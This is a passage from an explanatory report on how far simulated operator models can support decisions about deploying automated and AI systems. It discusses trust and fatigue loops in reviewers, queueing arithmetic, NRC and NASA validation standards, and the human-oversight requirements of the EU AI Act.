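Such models can be useful because some conclusions need only rough numbers. In the illustration, an organisation can't detect poor review from the approval rate under any detection curve as long as faults are rare, because the rate can only vary between 98% and 100%. The organisation can act on this immediately by planting faults and quickly reporting any that reviewers miss. Writing down the links also makes the assumptions easier to criticise. For example, the effect of review order in Turan's simulation is easy to find because readers can inspect the equation.

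The argument against using models this way is that a modeller can build a feedback loop for almost any feared failure, and the simulation will then produce it. The result can also depend on the parameter values as well as the mechanism. The reviewer in the illustration either recovers or stops reading altogether depending on whether n is 1 or 2, and nobody has measured n. A plausible mechanism can also mislead designers about what to fix. Turan's simulation makes fatigue look like the main problem, but in Anthropic's test most of the failure was present before fatigue set in. Clare's mechanism was plausible too, but across all participants, priming operators to distrust the scheduler didn't improve the search.

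On balance, these models are useful for deciding what to measure but poor for setting limits, such as how many requests a person may review in an hour. The objection about fears is strongest when no evidence could count against the feedback loop, so the modeller should say in advance what evidence would.

To test the trust loop, an organisation could randomly assign reviewers to one of two agents, one that often makes obvious mistakes and one that rarely does, and plant the same few subtle faults in both agents' work. If the loop is real, after some weeks the people reviewing the apparently reliable agent should spend less time on each request and catch fewer planted faults than the other group. If both groups catch about the same share, and the experiment was large enough to detect a difference that matters, the modeller should remove the loop from the model.

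## How much weight a simulated prediction can carry in a decision to deploy

A designer can use a simulated operator to narrow the list of designs to test with people, to choose the conditions for those tests, or to replace the tests entirely. These uses need different evidence because the harm from a wrong prediction differs between them.

### Narrowing the list of designs

A model only has to rank designs better than chance to be useful here. Suppose its scores for 625 combinations of design features have a correlation of r with real operators' performance, and both are normally distributed. The six designs with the highest scores will beat the average design by about 2.6r standard deviations. Even an r of 0.3 gives an advantage of about 0.8 standard deviations.

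If only the shortlisted designs are tested in trials, the trials can expose a bad design on the shortlist but not a good one that the model rejected. Adding a few rejected designs, picked at random, takes little extra work and helps guard against this. If they do as well as the shortlisted designs, the model's ranking was probably no help.

The ranking should also stay the same when doubtful assumptions change. Clare simulated operators who become overloaded at 50% utilisation and others who cope up to 90%. The best rate of intervention was 4.5 search tasks per two minutes for the first group and 6 for the second, but performance hardly differed between those rates, so that range is a reasonable place to start trials.

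Clare's estimate for typical operators, 3.5 to 5.5 interventions per two minutes, is less convincing. Clare says it agrees with earlier experiments in which prompts every 30 to 45 seconds worked best, but that is 2.7 to 4 prompts per two minutes, so the ranges barely overlap. A prompt to replan also differs from a search task.

### Finding conditions worth testing

Rough numbers and a plausible mechanism are enough to justify an extra test session, because a false alarm would waste only that session. But treating a model's failure to find a problem as evidence of safety is dangerous. CHAS, for example, leaves out boredom, so it would never identify a long, quiet shift as a risk.

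A military workload model had a similar gap. IMPRINT, a US Army tool, breaks a job into tasks and estimates their combined demand on mental resources such as vision and hearing. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) used it to study automation that takes over a task or hands it back to keep the operator's workload manageable. Rowan compared the resulting models with measurements from 120 people, 40 in each of three experiments. Workload stayed higher for a time after control of a task switched between person and machine, and Rowan concludes that models need to include this effect.

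The omission could change a design decision. Suppose the automation frees 20% of the operator's time, but switching it on and off again takes 60 seconds of extra work. The automation then saves time only if it stays on for more than five minutes. A model that leaves out this extra work would show a benefit however briefly the automation ran.

### Replacing a trial with people

A model that replaces a trial has to get the numbers right as well as the ranking. For example, the designer might need to know whether 95% of operators will catch a fault within a minute. The best evidence of this accuracy would be a record of correct forecasts, made in advance, for similar operators and changes, covering the slowest people as well as the average. CHAS lacks that record because its forecasts failed for the participants as a whole.

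Simulation is on firmer ground when it rejects a design. In the simple queue described earlier, the share of tasks that wait longer than t before the operator starts on them is

ρ × exp[−(1 − ρ)t / S],

where ρ is utilisation and S is the average task time. With 20-second tasks, 11% wait more than a minute at 50% utilisation and 44% at 80%. If every task must start within a minute, the design fails even with a simulated operator who never tires or makes a mistake. As long as the arrival rate and task times are realistic, the designer doesn't need to recruit people to confirm it.

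The best argument for replacing trials with simulation is that trials are too small to measure rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of operators would miss an unexpected fault, a researcher would need about 300 people to face it without a single miss. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a more typical experiment, with usable data from 50 of 72 volunteers. In a driving simulator, an automated car began following the vehicle ahead too closely, with or without a warning, in light or heavy traffic. Each person faced all four conditions, so only about a dozen faced any given condition first, before they had seen the car fail.

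Estimating the rate of a rare failure requires a model, but the estimate depends heavily on what the modeller assumes about the slowest operators. A sensible compromise is to measure reaction times and detection rates in trials, combine them in the model, and check its predictions in conditions where people fail often enough for the failures to be counted. Correa-Jullian and colleagues intend their results to be used in risk models in this way.

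### Where CHAS applies

Clare limits CHAS to a single operator with a moderate to high workload who guides vehicles remotely from a computer. The vehicles must be able to plan their own work from general goals, so the model is unsuitable for manual steering or for people working alongside robots. It also assumes that the operator understands the situation from the start and that the scheduler's plans can be improved.

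Clare leaves open whether results from students in a simulator would apply to a wider population, or to missions with expensive vehicles and lives at stake. Clare recommends the model only for gradual changes to an existing system.

Within those limits, CHAS could help narrow a list of designs or suggest conditions to test. Clare also proposes a general version for air traffic control, railways, factories and satellites, which replaces "area searched" with "mission goals completed". Every curve in the model would need to be fitted again with new data. Many of these industries also still use one central scheduler, which Clare says would take far more of the operator's effort than CHAS allows for.

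### What the US nuclear regulator asks for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects people to take part in the final test of a control room. NUREG-0711, the guide its staff use to review control room designs, asks applicants to have real crews work through realistic scenarios on a plant simulator. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out a method and review criteria for these tests.

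Participants should be representative of the people who will do the job, such as licensed operators, rather than trainers or engineers. Applicants should exclude members of the design organisation, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they perform well. The people who run the validation must have had no part in the design. By these criteria, neither Clare's students nor Mkrtchyan's unusually attentive volunteers would qualify as participants in a control room validation.

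The scenarios should include high workload, fatigue, a sudden rush after a quiet period, and situations designed to provoke errors. Applicants should not rely too much on textbook accidents or on scenarios that are easy to run. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the applicant must resolve the problem before the design is accepted. Even good results need a margin of error, because performance may vary more in the plant than in the test.

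Models still have a role. A nuclear plant's risk analysis includes assumptions about how operators will diagnose and respond to accidents, and the NRC asks applicants to validate the most important ones before they finish calculating the risk.

For less important actions or simple controls outside the main control room, the NRC lets an applicant analyse the task instead of simulating it with people. A minor change to an existing plant may not need a full validation either, if it should have little or no overall effect on workload or errors. Clare intends CHAS for gradual changes, but a change that a designer is simulating because it might overload the operator would not qualify for this exemption.

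### How NASA grades a simulation

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) applies to all kinds of simulation and draws partly on the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. It grades a simulation's importance by how bad the consequences of a decision could be and how much the decision depends on the simulation. That dependence is "controlling" if there is no other evidence and "negligible" if there are ample test data from the real system.

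NASA recommends applying the whole standard when a simulation has at least a "moderate" influence on a decision that could lead to someone's death. The influence can be lower only if there are test data from the real system in its real environment, and more simulations can't replace those data.

NASA also grades how well the developers have validated the model:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient |
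| 1 | The model's concept suits the problem |
| 2 | Results match data from a similar system for at least some important outputs |
| 3 | Results match the real system in a representative environment for all important outputs |
| 4 | Results match the real system in its actual environment for all outputs and across its whole range of operation |

(At levels 2 to 4, a match with a more detailed model that has itself reached that level also counts.)

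For real unmanned vehicles, CHAS would reach level 2 at best, because its data come from simulators and it leaves out important outcomes such as mistaken strikes. A separate scale grades how closely the proposed use resembles earlier ones. A model's first use scores at most 1 on this scale, so a new operator model would start near the bottom however well it fitted old data.

The standard requires the analyst to report the scores but lets each project decide what is good enough. If someone uses a model outside the range in which its developers tested it, the results must carry a warning that states which limit was exceeded, by how much, and how this might affect the results. A CHAS forecast for an operator on a quiet night shift would need such a warning. In a revised handbook, NASA (2025) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

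### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

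The article does not specify how to show that oversight works. It sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't mention trials with operators. Developers may still need some evidence, because other articles of the Act cover risk management and technical documentation.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist covering items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. Or researchers could watch people oversee the system and record whether they notice errors, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation could satisfy every item while its reviewers missed most faults. Trials measure how well people oversee the system, but they cost far more, and the results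 may not apply to another workplace or an updated system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a trial when the checklist gives an unclear result.

Simulation could make the trials cheaper by showing which conditions to test, and perhaps which updates are likely to change reviewers' workload enough to justify a new trial. It can't show that reviewers will recognise an error, because the modeller has to supply the detection rate.

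These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

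Technical standards may settle what counts as evidence before then. DIN, Germany's standards body, published a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Its contents list includes clauses on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Queueing models could help with reaction time and overload, but testing for automation bias requires human participants.

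A weak testing clause in the final standard could let a company comply without showing that its overseers catch errors. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, as iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) explains. In the meantime, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers practical recommendations. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is the draft of a separate international document.

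### What a modeller should disclose

Anyone who uses a simulated prediction to support deployment should disclose at least the following. The right-hand column shows possible entries for CHAS.

| Item | Entry for CHAS |
|---|---|
| Boundary | One remote operator; no boredom, vehicle failures or mistaken strikes |
| Data | Four simulator experiments, mostly with students; repeated trust ratings only in the last |
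| Fitted parameters | Starting trust, starting expectations and three delays, fitted again for each older experiment |
| Baseline comparison | Against a constant search speed, no consistent advantage in final coverage |
| Forecasts recorded beforehand | Effects on coverage of priming, a displayed target and delayed information |
| Failed forecasts | All three, for the participants as a whole |
| Range of conditions | Missions of up to 30 minutes with moderate to high workload |

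A modeller can easily leave out failed forecasts. To prevent this, the modeller could give dated forecasts to someone outside the design team before the trial begins and have that person publish how each one compared with the results.
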